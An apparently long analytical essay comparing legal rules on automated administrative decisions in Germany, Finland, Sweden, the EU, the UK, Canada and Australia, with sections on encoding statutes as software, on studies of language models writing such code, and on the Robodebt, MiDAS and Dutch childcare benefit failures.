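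When German legislators introduced section 35a, they also amended section 24 of the same act to require an authority using automation to consider relevant facts that a party supplies and that the automatic procedure would not have found. For example, the authority would have to consider a party's explanation of late wages if it could affect the result, even if the online form had no room for it.

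Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 does not contain section 35a's restrictions, so Bavarian authorities have more freedom over what to automate. They must regularly check their decision-making algorithms for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. They must also offer non-digital advice and hearings, with contact details that are easy to find.

### Finland's two routes and Sweden's open door

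Chapter 8b of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 May 2023, contains the country's general rules on automated decisions. The official text, Finlex's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), defines an automated decision as one that concludes a case without a natural person checking and approving it. Under section 53e, an authority may automate a case if it contains nothing requiring case-by-case consideration, or if an official or other handler has already assessed the matters that do. An English summary by the PRH, Finland's patent and registration office, joins these two conditions with "and", but the statute uses "or".

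The second route fits the hardship payment well. Once an official has recorded that the claimant had good cause, software can do the rest and issue the decision without anyone having to look at the file again. German law can allow the same result on a different basis. Section 35a does not apply when an official handles one stage of a procedure, because the procedure is then only partly automated.

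Automated decisions in Finland must follow processing rules that people have drawn up beforehand from the applicable law. The KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) applies this requirement in the formal decision by which a Finnish employment agency introduced automated statements on jobseekers' benefit rights. The agency uses only rule-based logic, not learned models. Its rules cover which cases enter the automated process, when a case leaves it and how the system forms the result. A case goes to an official if the jobseeker volunteers a statement, and may do so if the jobseeker's declaration conflicts with the agency's existing information. For at least five years after closing a case, the agency must be able to show which rules determined the outcome and where an official took part.

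"Case-by-case consideration" leaves more room for automation than it first appears to. According to the government bill, as the KEHA Centre cites it, some cases can be automated because the answer follows unambiguously from the law and the facts. Others can be automated even though the law leaves a great deal open to interpretation, because the authority has a settled practice of deciding such cases the same way. This is a sensible rule where officials have thought a question through. But Lipsky's officials also had settled practices, many of them adopted for lack of time. On this reading, an office that for ten years has refused every excuse involving a pet might programme the refusal without anyone asking whether the practice was right.

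The right to review is the main protection against that. Under section 53f, an authority may automate a decision about a natural person only if that person can ask the same authority, or one belonging to the same data controller, to correct it in full and free of charge. This condition does not apply if the decision only approves a claim that concerns nobody else. Section 53e bars an authority from automating its answer to a request for correction, so a person should handle complaints about automated decisions. Special legislation allows exceptions. Finnish Customs has begun using automation for some review requests under its own statute, though it does not automate sanctions against customers. Under section 53g, an automated decision must state that it was made automatically and where the public can read the authority's decision to introduce the system.

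Chapter 8b does not restrict assistive automation or cover other stages of a case, according to a presentation published on Hankeikkuna (2023), the Finnish government's project register. A machine-learning model may therefore recommend a decision that it could not lawfully issue.

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 July 2018, has no discretion test. Section 28 allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically, and it applies equally to a pension increase and a child protection order. The act's general rules on objectivity, proportionality and reasons apply however the agency decides, so it cannot ignore the circumstances of a case. A system that refused every waiver could therefore break Swedish law because of how it handled the cases. In Germany, the absence of an official would be enough for a breach.

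### Serious effects and meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article does not mention discretion. Refusing a social benefit clearly has a legal effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that European data protection authorities have read this right as a prohibition that applies even when nobody invokes it. A French law of 1978 already barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed human behaviour.

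Article 22 contains three exceptions. A solely automated decision is allowed if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the third. Under the other two, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data or other especially sensitive information, as many benefit decisions are.

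The Finnish government's bill was meant to supply the national legal basis that the GDPR requires, and chapter 8b therefore includes its own right to correction. Sweden's section 28 authorises automation briefly and sets out no safeguards. It probably could not satisfy Article 22 without the rules on hearings, reasons and appeals elsewhere in Swedish law. Article 22 is narrower than the procedure acts in one respect, because it protects individuals. A company that loses a permit because of a faulty program can invoke section 35a but generally not Article 22.

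Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under the data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines, an official who approves every result provides only a "token review", and the decision still falls under Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and landlords. A woman who had been refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The company gave her only general information and argued that the bank made the decisions.

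The Court held that the score can be an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score. The bank could not explain a calculation it had not made, and the company that calculated the score would not owe the applicant an explanation because it had not made a decision.

The same reasoning applies to public bodies. Suppose a data office scores housing applications for fraud, and officials in a separate housing department reject nearly every applicant who scores above 80. Although an official signs each refusal, the score may be the decision that Article 22 covers. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a commentator's objection that the older criterion, whether a human intervened at all, was objective, whereas a score's influence is uncertain and difficult for the affected person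 to prove. The objection has some force. A rejected applicant sees only one refusal and would need the housing department's records on hundreds of others to show that officials nearly always followed the score. But under the older criterion, the department could have avoided Article 22 just by having an official sign each refusal.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by rewriting the right it grants as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a business could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The exception for decisions authorised by law, which matters most to public bodies, would have stayed. Rijo's explanation of the law in October 2026 still set out the original wording.

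The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the system itself. It classes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Under the act, people must be able to oversee such a system and should be aware of automation bias, but an official does not generally have to decide each case. The act excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so many benefit calculations fall outside it. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. An agency should check the consolidated text for the date that applies to its system.

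The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Decisions that meet both tests are generally allowed, but Article 22B still restricts those that use sensitive data. For example, a solely automated disability benefit decision that relies on medical information needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest. The safeguards in Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, require that people receive information about significant automated decisions and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest them. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count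 as meaningful involvement.

Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards in Article 22C do not cover a decision in which a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Two claimants could receive the same refusal from the same model, and the one whose file an official had read would lack those rights. She could still rely on ordinary administrative law, including the *Tameside* duty, which requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information. Agencies therefore have a reason to describe an official's role as meaningful. Whether it is meaningful in practice depends on the official's time, information and authority.

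Canada's federal government avoids this threshold by regulating decision support and full automation together. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions or assessments related to them. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces one of four levels:

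| Level | Likely effect on people's rights, health or economic interests | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human |

Other duties, such as outside review, also become stricter with the level, which depends on a points score. Up to a quarter of the available points gives level I, up to half gives level II, and so on. A department that scores at least 80 per cent on its precautions can take 15 per cent off the total. In the Canadian scheme, the first test, whether the system will replace human decisions that require judgement or discretion, is only one of the questions that contribute to the score. The directive's weakness is that each department assesses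 its own system. A department that underestimates the harm of a wrong decision can end up at level II, where a human decision-maker is not required.

### Two decisions under both tests

The tests can give opposite answers. Suppose a widow applies for a survivor's pension one day after a fixed legal deadline that allows no exceptions. Both dates are on record, and the refusal will cost her £700 a month for life. Now take the warehouse worker from the hardship scheme, and suppose the city waives her £550 repayment. If a separate system handles each kind of decision, the results are these:

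| | Pension refused under a fixed deadline | £550 repayment waived |
|---|---|---|
| Anything to weigh? | No | Yes |
| Germany, section 35a | Machine may decide if a legal provision permits it | Official must decide |
| Finland, section 53e | Machine may decide, if she can seek free review | Official must assess the case first, unless a settled practice covers it |
| Effect on the person | Severe and lasting | Small and favourable |
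| Canada's directive | Official must decide, if the system is level III or IV | Machine may decide, if the system is level I or II |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Needs legal authority and safeguards | Needs legal authority and safeguards |

Under the discretion test, a machine may refuse the pension, but an official must decide whether to waive the debt. Canada's impact levels reverse this, requiring an official to make the pension decision and allowing a machine to waive the debt. Article 22 of the GDPR treats the two decisions alike because both have a legal effect, although the warehouse worker has little reason to contest the waiver of her debt. Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act would allow a machine to make either decision.

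Each test misses something. An official who must decide the widow's case has no lawful power to grant the pension, but she can still notice that the post room stamped the claim a day late, or that a different pension has no deadline. Checking facts and finding the right rule matter more when a mistake costs £700 a month, yet the discretion test does not require a human to do either. The discretion test would also have given little protection against Robodebt, whose calculations left no choice to anyone and went wrong because of the income data.

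The impact test overlooks small discretionary choices that no official has made. If a machine decides thousands of £550 waivers, each person may lose little, but the program's designers will have set the city's policy on debt relief. A court could find that this fetters the waiver power, even though every decision was at impact level I. An agency that applies only one of the two tests should at least consider the other before it automates.

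### Australia's unfinished framework

Australian courts have faced the more basic question of whether a computer-generated letter is a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer had asked the tax office to cancel the interest on his debts. An official entered some details into a template, and the system produced a letter offering to settle the whole debt, including interest, for about A$839,000 if the taxpayer paid by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

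Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The taxpayer had the letter, but no official had concluded that he should be excused from paying the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He argued that the legal concept of a decision cannot stay fixed while technology changes how agencies make decisions, and he thought it unfair to let an agency disown its letters by pointing to what an official had privately thought.

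If the majority's approach applied to full automation, a person might receive a refusal from a machine and find that there was no decision to challenge. German scholars have discussed a similar problem, because an administrative act traditionally expresses an authority's intention and a machine has none. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer answer that German law already recognises permits that arise when an authority stays silent past a deadline. Legislation can also treat silence as a refusal. A government amendment described in the Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) would treat a request to reassess someone's disability funding as refused if the agency has not decided it within 90 days, and the person could still seek review even though nobody had reached a conclusion.

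Australian statutes use the same technique for computers. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which is for agencies that want new legislation drafted, says a system needs express legislative authority to make decisions under an act. The provision should also name an office-holder with ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the machine's decision as that person's. This avoids the problem in *Pintarich*, because the law treats the office-holder as the decision-maker whether or not anyone has thought about the case.

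The guidance separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that require judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person, has made reasonable efforts or should receive a licence. Agencies are to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating judgement-based decisions. Parliamentary committees will also ask whether a system might fetter a discretion by applying preset criteria inflexibly. None of this forbids automation, and Parliament can authorise anything the constitution permits. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel describes its notes as a starting point, not official policy.

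The government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, shows how far a law can go in authorising automated decisions. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists automated administrative decisions among the things the bill would permit. The government has described the purpose as processing claims and payments. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher objected in a University of Technology Sydney article (2026) that the bill expressly covers decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgement. A machine could then decide who gets into the scheme and what support they need. The bill would also remove the regular internal review of automated decisions and let the agency's chief executive decide when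 to intervene. In Finland, automating decisions without such a review would normally be unlawful.

The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July 2026. According to the Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This gives people notice but does not limit which decisions the agency may automate. On 18 August, the government moved further amendments in the Senate that added safeguards for recovering debts but listed no change on automation.

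Australia has no general statute on automated decisions, although the royal commission into Robodebt recommended a legal framework and a monitoring body in July 2023. In July 2026 the government moved towards a framework led by the Attorney-General, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026. In her second-reading speech, quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she complained that the government had accepted the commission's recommendations but had not carried them out.

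Chaney's bill combines the two tests. According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking page OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions. It would also require a risk assessment before automation, an explanation for the people affected, and a way for a human to override high-risk systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could audit agencies, and a public register would list their systems.

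The risk-based half comes from *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, March 2026), which suggested treating a use as high-risk if it seriously affects someone's rights, is highly complex or has minimal human oversight. Cancelling a welfare payment would be an example. Chaney wanted the rules to cover ordinary rule-based software as well as AI, because existing government policy put mandatory duties only on AI, which most automated decisions did not use. That policy would not have covered Robodebt, or the aged care tool whose results assessors could not override. More than 80 per cent of the 761 people who answered her survey were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to help make decisions. However, the respondents came from one constituency, and their discomfort does not show which decisions a machine would get wrong.

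The general bar on automating discretion would be the biggest change from current Australian practice, but how much it would cover depends on the exceptions. Chaney's bill would regulate automation that other acts authorise and would not grant any new power to automate. If both bills became law, the courts would have to decide whether the NDIS agency's express permission to automate discretionary decisions still applied despite the general bar.

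## Automating decisions governed by formal rules

If formal rules settle every step of a decision, an official who reviews it has no lawful discretion and can only correct mistakes or introduce them. This is the basic case for letting software decide alone. When the rules are looser, officials may add personal judgments, as they once did with Dutch student grants. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials at the education ministry used to assess every applicant personally. A woman might get less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that people with cars could pay for their own studies. Software that has no data on sewing or cars will treat two students with the same recorded circumstances alike.

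Software is also fast. Finnish Customs issued about 13.7 million decisions in 2024, about 13.4 million of them automatically. At one minute each, the automatic decisions would have kept about 140 officials busy for a year. A lawyer can also read a rule-based system's rules before the first claim comes in. After a complaint, the agency can rerun the case to see which condition decided it, which it can't do with an official's memory.

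Full automation may also improve the legal quality of decisions. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that decisions were much more legally sound when an expert system supported them completely. Most of the errors arose where the system covered only part of the decision and staff relied on it too heavily. For mass decisions under detailed rules, an official partly supervising a program may therefore make worse decisions than either would alone.

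The drawback is that a program repeats its mistakes as consistently as it applies the law. A clerk who misreads an income limit harms her own claimants until a colleague notices, but the same error in a program harms every claimant whose case depends on that limit. An agency that automates therefore has to resolve most legal questions before it issues any decisions.

### Turning a statute into a program

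Governments call this work "rules as code". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began doing this in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to suit digital administration since that year. The French finance administration has written parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. The city with the hardship payment would have to do the same work on a smaller scale.

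The city first has to choose which text to work from. Its application form, staff manual and website may describe the income limit slightly differently, but the statute, its regulations and binding court rulings take priority. The city also needs the version that applied on the date of the claim, which can be hard to establish. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied whether Korean listed companies counted as small or medium enterprises, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. The answer depends on at least five provisions in four layers of law. One of them is attached to a 2014 amendment and is not mentioned in the main text of the statute. It let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018.

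Bae encoded the Korean rules by hand in a program and compared its results with the disclosures in the companies' annual reports. For 2015 to 2017, the results matched 83 to 86 per cent of the disclosures when the program left out the 2014 provision, and 89 or 90 per cent when the provision was included. Judged by the disclosures, a programmer who worked carefully from the current definition alone would have got well over a hundred more yearly company records wrong and seen no sign of an error in the code.

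Next, the city has to turn each legal term into a data field. Even for an exact-sounding condition such as "received no more than £1,200 in the calendar month", the programmer has to know whether it means pay before or after tax, whether a tax refund counts, and which register supplies the figure. For "dependent child", the programmer has to know how to treat a child who spends alternate weeks with each parent. If a legal provision settles the question, the programmer can note it next to the field. Otherwise, somebody with authority over the scheme has to choose an answer and record the reason.

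Each field also needs a value for "unknown". If the program has no record of a missed appointment, the claimant may have attended them all, or the job centre's log may not have arrived. A program that assumes none were missed in both cases will pay some people by mistake, and one that counts missing information against the claimant can do much more harm.

The programmer can then encode the conditions. A decision table is a common format, because officials who cannot program can check it line by line:

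| Income in the month | Six months' residence | Missed appointment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over £1,200 | Any answer | Any answer | Refusal |
| £1,200 or less | No | Any answer | Refusal |
| £1,200 or less | Yes | None | Payment |
| £1,200 or less | Yes | Yes, and an official found good cause | Payment |
| £1,200 or less | Yes | Yes, and an official found no good cause | Refusal |
| £1,200 or less | Yes | Yes, but nobody has considered the reason | To an official |
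| An unknown or disputed answer that could change the result | | | To an official |

Exceptions make the coding harder. Suppose a later regulation excludes disaster relief from income unless it replaces lost wages. A claimant earned £1,000 and received £500 in relief for wages she lost in a flood. Her income under the regulation is £1,500, so she does not qualify. A program that stops at the first exception will ignore the £500 and pay her. Statutes often state a general rule first and put the exceptions elsewhere. *Closing the Loop* (2026) identifies this pattern as the idea behind Catala. Code with the same structure is easier for a lawyer to compare with the statute.

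Testing should begin at the threshold, with incomes of exactly £1,200 and £1,200.01. The city can then run past claims through the program and have somebody examine every result that differs from the original decision. Officials make mistakes, so the error could be in either the program or the original decision, and past appeals can help determine which. Test cases written by lawyers are better than past claims. Bae reports that a reimplementation of the French tax code passed all 476 usable cases from the tax administration's private tests for 2018.

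A solver, a program that searches all possible inputs, can also check general properties of the code. *Closing the Loop* gives the example that no taxpayer should owe a negative amount of tax. For the hardship payment, a solver could check that an extra child never reduces the payment. Such checks find some errors that tests on past cases miss because the combination of facts has not yet occurred.

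Finally, the city has to decide which claims go to a person instead of the program. The last two rows of the table cover gaps that the program can detect, but claimants also need a way to reach a person themselves, such as a box for anything the form did not ask, which someone then has to read. In November 2019 Finland's Deputy Ombudsman criticised the tax authority because it was unclear how its automated decisions had taken account of information it had requested from taxpayers.

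### Discretion moves to the designers

Each of these steps leaves a choice to the people who build the software, not to the software itself. Bovens and Zouridis made this argument in 2002, based on studies of student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. They described three types of organisation. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials handle cases and use computers at most to keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through a program that structures and largely determines the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles ordinary cases, and the system designers are the central figures.

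The student grants office went through all three. By the early 1980s, its officers could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A detailed new statute in 1986 removed even that role. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the application only if the student objected. Later, students entered their own data, and the typing jobs began to disappear.

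Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could settle for a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if, for example, a road sign had been missing. Then a new law moved ordinary offences out of criminal procedure and set fixed fines, which cameras and computers could impose. A missing sign no longer affected the amount. The automated system could not assess circumstances, so it needed a law that did not require such an assessment.

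According to Bovens and Zouridis, the designers of such systems are the successors of Lipsky's street-level officials. They decide which definition to use, how to make a vague term precise and which databases to connect. The designers of the student grants system, for instance, built into the algorithm a reading of the travel expenses rules that an administrative court later rejected. Because such a reading works like a general rule, Bovens and Zouridis thought that parliament should be able to examine it, as it does legislation.

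"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" limits its argument to "decision-making factories", large agencies that handle routine cases under detailed law, and does not extend it to teaching, nursing or policing. Its two Dutch cases show that an agency can remove officials from ordinary cases without any public debate about whether it should, but they cannot show how common this change is.

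Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* with two newer cases. In 2014, computers made 77 per cent of the decisions on Dutch child benefit, which had just under two million claimants. Officials made the rest, mostly because the case had a fraud flag or a foreign element, such as a birth abroad. Computers also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. A person's official income then passed to other agencies, which used it for means-tested benefits, so an error in one decision could affect several more.

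Zouridis and colleagues also found that the decision rules, which were supposed to be open to inspection, were "virtually untraceable" in both systems. Programmers had added to the old software for years, and even IT specialists could no longer separate the rules from the rest of the process. Some rules were in the online forms. The systems also could not always delete a retracted entry and could only attach a note saying it was wrong, which could make past decisions difficult to correct. A rule-based system is therefore open to inspection only if the agency keeps its legal rules separate from the other code and records the source of each rule.

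The people who design automated systems have discretion in practice. At the Dutch agency that collects fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes new applications and changes. Managers formally approve the proposals, but the developers largely steer what gets built. Staff who enter information also keep some discretion, since they can influence the result through what they enter, much as Boston's housing staff once did with their files.

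Evidence from front-line staff only weakly supports the idea that automation reduces their discretion. In *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Eighty-two used INSPECT, which produced a verdict from their observations, and they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from that verdict. These inspectors felt slightly less free than their colleagues and applied the rules slightly more strictly. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they also took the views of others, such as fellow inspectors, somewhat more into account. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they explained the rules or considered mitigating circumstances.

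The effects were small, and those on felt freedom and attention to others' views were significant only at the 10 per cent level. Feeling less free did not explain why the INSPECT users were stricter. De Boer and Raaphorst compared users with non-users at one point in time, so the two groups may already have differed before the system arrived. The minister cancelled INSPECT in April 2019 because of its cost and poor management. The system supported inspectors' decisions rather than making them, so the survey does not show what happens under full automation, when no inspector is involved.

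### When different people encode the same law

Designers have more power when competent encoders would often turn the same rules into different programs. In an Australian experiment by Witt and colleagues (2021), which Bae summarises, legally trained people independently encoded parts of the Copyright Act. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the meaning of key terms. This suggests that encoders should agree on these meanings before anybody writes code, even if they are legally trained.

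Such differences can change outcomes. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes the electronic counting of council votes in New South Wales. The law was unclear about which transfer of votes counted as the "last" when several candidates won seats at the same count. The official specification gave one version of the rule in words and another in its program outline. The certified software followed the defective version, which changed who won a council seat.

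Language models can now encode a legal provision in minutes, which makes it easier to compare several encodings. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and similar terms. A solver then searched for cases where the two trees in each pair gave different results. Of the 304 pairs that shared enough structure for a useful comparison, only about half were logically equivalent. Trees that shared more of their structure were no more likely to agree.

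One test case concerned software that infers people's race from their faces and is marketed to police forces. Four models' versions of the EU's AI Act prohibited the software, and four others allowed it. They differed because some models treated a clause on law enforcement as a separate exception, while others treated it as part of a narrower one. Commentators on the act also disagree about this clause. In another case, a model mistakenly required both of two conditions when either was enough.

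Vernie and Grabmair deliberately chose complicated provisions and gave the models no guidelines or case law, so agreement would probably be higher than half for a simple rule such as an income limit. Agreement doesn't prove correctness, because two models can share an error, as two did in the same experiment. An agency can still use the method by having two teams, or two models, encode a rule separately and using a solver to list the cases where the programs differ. A lawyer can then decide how the rule applies to each case before it affects a claimant.

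The best models do far better on material that officials have already made precise. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, asked seven models to turn US tax forms and their instructions into code, with a separate function for each box on the form. They tested the programs on returns that accountants wrote independently. For the 2025 tax year, the program that OpenAI's GPT-6 wrote in a single pass got 95 per cent of the returns entirely right. After the model ran the program on other sample returns and fixed the errors, the figure rose to 100 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went from 52.5 to 95 per cent with one repair method, while a small open model, Qwen 3.6 8B, got no return right by any method.

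When GPT-6 calculated the returns without writing a program, it got only 38 per cent exactly right, or 66 per cent with web search. An agency is therefore better off using a model to write a program that applies the rules than asking the model to apply them to each claimant. The program can also be rule-based even though a learned model drafted it, since people can read and test every line before it decides anything. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a test of models applying eligibility rules directly, mainly found that leading models fail on chains of exceptions, like the disaster relief rule, although they scored 100 per cent on two fairly simple requirements for British citizenship.

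A perfect score on the final test does not show that a program is correct in every case, because the sample returns that Han and colleagues used exercised only about 73 per cent of the branches, or alternative paths, in the 2025 programs. Separately, they compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference code and found that 43 were provably equivalent. Six of the other seven contained errors by the model. In the seventh, the reference code was wrong and gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions said $200,000. Tax forms are also unusually easy to encode, because the tax authority has already interpreted the statute in writing them.

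In Bae's Korean test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash worked from the law itself. When given the fullest selection of relevant provisions, it wrote rules that matched Bae's own program in 98.9 per cent of cases but matched the companies' disclosures in only 89.0 per cent. An agency that had checked the code against its own lawyer's reading would have thought it nearly perfect. The disclosures can also be wrong, because companies assess themselves. Bae examined a sample of the cases where his program disagreed with the disclosures and attributed about a third of them to ownership rules he had left out.

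One sentence in the 2014 provision has two plausible readings, which gave different results for 189 yearly company records. In their disclosures, the companies had followed Bae's reading in 130 of these. This is evidence of how people apply the rule, but a court could still adopt the other reading. The Korean study also included a second comparison, on German hospitals that must perform a minimum number of certain operations. The threshold was easy to encode, but no threshold rule could reproduce the insurers' decisions, because whether they had "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital's forecast was an evaluative judgement.

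### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefit

Australia's Robodebt used a simple program that did not match the law, because it averaged annual earnings when benefit depended on each fortnight's income. In a simplified example, a recipient may earn $150 a fortnight without any reduction, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job and claims benefit for the next 13. He truthfully reports no income while on benefit and receives the correct amount.

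The program spreads his annual earnings of $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights and therefore counts $1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefit. That is $850 above the free area, so the program calculates that his benefit should have been $425 lower each time. This creates a debt of $5,525, although he owes nothing.

Averaging would have given the right answer if he had earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Tests using only people with steady jobs would therefore have missed the error, which a single test case with a change of job halfway through the year would have exposed. The scheme also left people to disprove their debts, often with payslips several years old. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the government's unlawful debt claims at about A$1.76 billion, from some 433,000 people.

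Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program looked for discrepancies between claimants' statements and employers' records, and wrongly treated them as proof of fraud. A discrepancy may come from an employer's error, a misunderstood question or a lie, but under Michigan law only a deliberate falsehood was fraud. Deciding what someone intended requires a person to weigh the evidence, including the claimant's explanation.

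Claimants later sued, and a federal appeals court summarised their account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS sent people a short questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and gave them ten days to reply. If they did not reply, it recorded fraud. It also spread earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year, and could treat someone as dishonest for reporting no income in a week without work. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings the software made without human involvement and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong.

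A better formula would have prevented many of the false discrepancies, but MiDAS still could not have checked a claimant's intent. It needed an "unknown" value like the one in the city's decision table, because an unanswered questionnaire shows only that the agency does not have the claimant's explanation.

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, by contrast, much of the harm came from applying a harsh rule as the authorities then understood it. This benefit is separate from the child benefit that Zouridis and colleagues studied. The tax administration paid parents advances towards childcare fees, and parents had to pay part of the fees themselves. If a mother received €10,000 in a year but could prove she had paid only €1,900 of her €2,000 share, the administration could demand the whole €10,000 back.

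The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the law allowed proportionate demands. By then, tens of thousands of parents had faced demands that many could not pay. A parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

In the Dutch case, officials took many of the decisions, while software helped to choose whom they examined, partly through a risk model that used nationality. The scandal is therefore weak evidence against full automation. Officials who had to follow the official reading gave parents little protection. The scandal does show why an agency should ask how a rule will affect people in borderline cases before encoding it. If the agency had tested a case in which a parent was €100 short, a lawyer would have seen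 the absurd result.

### Comparing the safeguards

An agency can limit the damage from a wrong rule by automating approvals only. Finnish Customs generally issues an automatic decision only if it accepts the customer's declaration or application. If it intends to refuse, it hears the customer and an official decides. Narrow exceptions exist, for instance when a declaration lapses because the customer did not act in time. When a decision needs judgement, an official can also prepare it and put it to the customer, and the system may then confirm it if the customer does not object.

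Automating only approvals suits customs work, where nearly all declarations are acceptable. If the city rejected four in ten hardship claims, its officials would still have to handle those. The city would also have to define an approval carefully. A payment of £400 to someone who claimed £550 is partly a refusal, and stopping or recovering a payment is an adverse decision even if the original award was automatic. The Dutch parents received their advances without much difficulty, but they were harmed when the administration tried to recover the money.

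People rarely complain about overpayments, so an agency that automates only approvals has to look for mistakes itself, which it can do through random checks. Finnish Customs sends some cases suitable for automation to officials, selecting them partly at random and partly by risk criteria. Random selection is necessary because risk criteria find only the problems that somebody has already thought of.

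The sample has to be large enough to catch rare errors. If two decisions in every thousand are wrong, a random sample of 500 has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, and a sample of 1,500 has about a 95 per cent chance. The checker also needs evidence from outside the system. Rechecking Robodebt's arithmetic would have turned up no errors, but asking for a few payslips would have revealed that the debts were false.

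A hardship clause deals with a rule that gives the correct legal result but an unjust one. Bovens and Zouridis recommended such clauses for people whose circumstances do not fit the algorithm, along with a guarantee that a member of staff would assess an individual's situation on request. A hardship clause is itself a discretionary power, so the official who applies it must have authority to change the result, unlike the assessors who used Australia's aged care tool. Each of the three failures called for something slightly different:

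| Safeguard | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials take all adverse decisions | Useful if they ask for fortnightly pay | Useful if they hear the claimant | Little use, since officials often decided already |
| Random checks | Useful if checkers look beyond the annual figure | Useful if checkers look for evidence of intent | Little use while checkers accept the harsh reading |
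| Hardship clause | Wrong remedy, since the debts were false | Wrong remedy, since most people had committed no fraud | Useful, since an official could reduce the demand |

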